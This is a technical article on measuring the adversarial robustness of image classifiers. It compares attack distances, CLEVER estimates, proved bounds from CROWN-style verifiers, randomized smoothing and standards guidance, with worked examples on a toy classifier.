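| Model | Distances | Median | Mean | ρ(0.4) | ρ(0.65) | ρ(0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.66 | 100% | 60% | 0% |

A and B have equal means and A has the higher median, but B is far better against an attacker limited to perturbations of size 0.4. Someone who expects attacks up to that size should choose B, and would have chosen wrongly by comparing medians.

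The accuracy curves of real networks also cross. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured 30 defended networks with ensembles of minimum-norm attacks. At an L2 length of 0.5, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, a network trained only against L-infinity changes kept 70.3% accuracy, and one trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity changes together kept 58.9%. At larger budgets, the second network was more accurate. When they ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks by accuracy under AutoAttack at a range of L2 budgets, 17 moved by at least five places.

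They propose ranking networks by the area under the curve, which avoids choosing a budget. They divide this area by the area for an imaginary network that has, on each image, the largest distance found for any real network. The two networks score almost the same, 59.5% and 60.4%. But the area is just the mean distance, so models A and B would get the same score. The curve is more useful whenever the reader has a particular attacker in mind.

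An accuracy curve made from attack distances lies on or above the true one. If DeepFool's distances are three times too long on every image, the accuracy it gives at 0.3 is really the accuracy at 0.1. Such a curve can still help to reject a weaker model. If a quick attack on a new model gives a lower curve at every distance than a thorough evaluation gave for an established model, Scionis and colleagues reject the new model, because further attacks can only lower its curve. They need 4,000 passes through the network per image, whereas DeepFool may need only a few dozen. However, the established model's curve is also only an upper estimate, so a better attack on that model could still reverse the order. Ruling this out would take a proved lower bound for the established model.

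A fixed-budget attack is often the better tool for testing a single preset budget. At its standard L-infinity budgets, AutoAttack reduced accuracy further than the largest ensemble, which used 12,000 passes, on 8 of the 13 networks that Scionis and colleagues had held back for testing. In L2, the ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13. The ensemble's developers warn that it does not faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients, because all its attacks follow gradients.

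### Proving a lower bound instead of estimating it

Someone who turned to CLEVER for a lower bound can now often get a real one. The most widely used approach is bound propagation, which follows a whole ball of inputs through the network at once. Suppose the input $z$ of some ReLU can be anywhere between $l<0$ and $u>0$ while the image stays in the ball. CROWN, a method from 2018, encloses the ReLU's output between two straight lines:

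$$\alpha z\;\le\;\max(0,z)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

Substituting these lines layer by layer gives a linear lower bound on the margin, $m(x_0+\delta)\ge c+a\cdot\delta$, for every perturbation $\delta$ of length at most $r$. By Hölder's inequality, the smallest value of this bound is $c-r\|a\|_q$. If that value is positive, no such perturbation changes the decision.

The one-ReLU classifier that defeated CLEVER shows the difference. Its margin is $1-t-9\max(0,t-0.1)$, where $t$ is the distance moved along one direction. In a ball of radius $r$ above 0.1, $t$ runs from $-r$ to $r$, and the upper line meets the ReLU at $t=r$, where both equal $r-0.1$. The smallest value of the linear function is therefore

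$$1-r-9(r-0.1)=1.9-10r,$$

which is positive for every $r$ below 0.19. This is the true minimum perturbation, and the calculation is the same for 2 inputs as for 150,528, where CLEVER's score was 1.0.

In most networks, the lines leave some slack at every undecided ReLU, and the slack builds up with depth. α-CROWN tightens the bound by choosing the slopes $\alpha$ with gradient ascent. β-CROWN adds branch and bound, which treats the "on" and "off" cases of a ReLU as separate problems. With enough splitting, the verifier is complete.

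The combined tool, α,β-CROWN, came first of 13 tools in the 2026 verification competition. Its faculty adviser is Huan Zhang, one of CLEVER's developers. Ladner and colleagues list the networks that the tools faced, which include these image classifiers:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input numbers | Questions | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, fully connected | 575,000 and 1.1 million | 784 and 3,072 | 180 | 30 s |
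| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 100 s |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 20 min |

A network is on this list because someone posed queries about it, and a tool may leave any of them unanswered. Each query fixes its radius in advance, so the competition doesn't establish the largest radius at which each network is robust. A user who wants that figure has to repeat the query with different radii. Halving the search interval ten times, with a limit of 100 seconds per query, takes at most 17 minutes per image, but a query that times out can leave the user with a proved radius smaller than the largest one that holds. For comparison, the MNIST proofs by Tjeng and colleagues covered an L-infinity radius of 0.1.

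SuperSimple's method is a sensible place to start. Konstantin Kaulen entered the tool as a deliberately minimal baseline, and it came ninth. It attacks with PGD, then tries CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of them settles the question. It needs no commercial licence.

SobolBox, an entry in the competition, shares CLEVER's weakness. It samples the network's outputs, refines the extremes by optimisation and reports that a property holds if the resulting range contains no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", because the true range may be wider than the estimated one. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

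**Randomized smoothing** gives a guarantee for networks too large for a verifier, but it changes the classifier. *RDI* (2025), which proposes a robustness metric, credits the method to Cohen and colleagues (2019). The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times and returns the class that the network picks most often. If that class has probability at least $p>\tfrac12$ under the noise, no L2 change shorter than

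$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed decision, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

At the test classifier's input (1, 0.5), noise with $\sigma=0.25$ leaves the class unchanged with probability $p \approx 0.91$, which gives a radius of 0.34. In practice, $p$ has to be estimated from samples. 10,000 samples are typically enough to establish with 99.9% confidence that $p$ is at least 0.90, which reduces the radius to 0.32. This guarantee has a 0.1% chance of being wrong for that input, and it applies to the smoothed classifier, whose boundary differs from the original's.

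Random samples can give a guarantee for smoothing but not for CLEVER, because smoothing only requires an estimate of how often the network picks a class, while CLEVER requires an estimate of the steepest slope in a ball.

The number of samples limits the radius. Even if the classifier assigns all 100,000 noisy copies to the same class, the radius at 99.9% confidence is at most about $3.8\sigma$, or 0.95 for $\sigma=0.25$. More noise raises the limit but makes the images harder to classify. A later variant, also mentioned in *RDI*, combines a pre-trained denoising diffusion model with an accurate classifier.

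### Present use of DeepFool and CLEVER

Researchers still use both methods in 2025 and 2026, often in fields far from the original image benchmarks. The most common problem is overstating what a method provides. *RDI* places CLEVER among methods that give "provable lower bounds", but CLEVER's estimates are not provable bounds. The survey *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) correctly describes CLEVER as an estimate of the lower bound that is independent of attack algorithms.

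*Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026), which studies a mechanism borrowed from the eye, uses "worst-case robustness" for the L2 length of the perturbation that DeepFool returns within 100 iterations. The true worst case cannot be longer than this and may be shorter. The study also applies DeepFool to defences based on JPEG compression and reduced bit depth, where gradient masking could explain a long distance.

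Settings differ so much that two CLEVER scores may not be comparable. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) reports scores for four image networks, including a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, alongside attack success rates. It uses an L2 radius of 0.1, so no score can exceed 0.1, however robust the network is. It also samples only 100 points per input, about a five-thousandth of the original number. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports an average distance for each class of network traffic as its CLEVER score, and interprets a low value as meaning that the class's samples cluster tightly in feature space. That interpretation doesn't follow from CLEVER's formula, which divides a margin by a gradient norm, so the paper's scores shouldn't be compared with Weng and colleagues' without checking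 the code.

Papers most often use DeepFool as one of several attacks, which is reasonable. For example, *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) tests adversarial training against DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack.

Some papers alter DeepFool itself. *Towards Quantum Enhanced Adversarial Robustness with Rydberg Reservoir Learning* (2025) shrinks any DeepFool perturbation that exceeds a preset budget to fit that budget. On the test classifier with a budget of 0.4, the shortened perturbation still works because DeepFool had gone well past the boundary at 0.353. But if DeepFool stops just past the boundary, any shrinking will usually undo the attack, so the test becomes a weak fixed-budget attack. *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (2025),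 which studies attacks on a car's internal network, clips exploding gradients and shortens each step. Smaller steps may well find shorter perturbations, but the result is no longer comparable with plain DeepFool.

The training method in *DeepDefense* (2025) aligns the network's gradients with the input. The paper explains that DeepFool then searches along the input's own direction, in which most models are naturally most robust. A defence that works by steering gradients therefore needs to be tested with attacks that don't follow them, regardless of the distance DeepFool finds.

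### What official guidance asks for

The strictest relevant text is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), a standard on formal methods. Under this standard, statistical analysis can demonstrate robustness, but proving it requires some form of formal analysis. Some of these papers blur that distinction. A CLEVER score is a statistic, so it cannot prove robustness. The standard allows a formal analysis to end in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive outcome, and a DeepFool perturbation can serve as a counterexample.

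The standard uses "stability" to mean an unchanged output, and one of its example questions is "what is the largest stable domain?" For an L-p ball around one image, the answer is the size of the minimum perturbation. A stability criterion must specify the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property. It must also hold over the whole stated domain, so a set of tested examples isn't enough. Comparisons between networks require the same task, domain and objective. Comparing two networks' L2 distances therefore doesn't meet this requirement if one is measured on pixels from 0 to 1 and the other on rescaled pixels. The standard also warns that a guarantee for one test image doesn't extend to the others.

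The main reference in the United States is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines common terms for attacks and mitigations, and classes adversarial examples as evasion attacks. According to an OECD summary, it pairs each category of attack with mitigations and an assessment of their limits. The taxonomy helps evaluators state which attacker a test represents, but it doesn't validate any particular score. In a presentation of the work, Vassilev says that nobody can maximise accuracy and adversarial robustness at once, so organisations have to set priorities. Readers can't see that choice in a robustness figure unless accuracy on unperturbed inputs is reported with it.

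### A model report

A report on a test set should give the number of images and how the evaluator chose them, the clean accuracy, the curve of robust accuracy, and the share of failed runs for each attack. It should also name the software and numerical precision used to confirm each adversarial example. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues checked every claimed counterexample in one fixed version of the software, to keep borderline results reproducible.

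The report for the test classifier at a single input fits in a table. The CLEVER score there uses the exact steepest slope in the ball. Sampling would give nearly the same slope because the classifier has only two input variables.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | (1, 0.5), margin 2, no limits on either value |
| Norm | L2, in the input's own units |
| Attack settings | DeepFool on logits, both classes, overshoot 0.02, at most 50 iterations |
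| Failed runs | 0 of 1 |
| Distances found | DeepFool 0.456, after a line search 0.353, after a projection and a second line search 0.350 |
| Smallest distance found | 0.350, an upper bound |
| CLEVER score | 0.281, an estimate and not a bound; R = 0.353, 500 batches of 1,024 points |
| Proved lower bound | 0.342, from the second-order formula with the exact curvature |
| Check for masking | Gradient norm 4.472 at the input; line searches in 360 directions, without gradients, also give 0.350 |
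| Check on CLEVER | Score below the smallest distance; steepest slope on the line to the adversarial example 7.01, below the estimated maximum of 7.12 |
| Not tested | Other inputs, other norms, changes outside the L-p family |

These entries show that a perturbation of L2 length 0.350 changes the decision at this input and that no perturbation shorter than 0.342 does. Without the proved bound, we could claim only that the minimum perturbation has length at most 0.350, and give 0.281 as an unproved estimate of a distance within which the decision stays the same.
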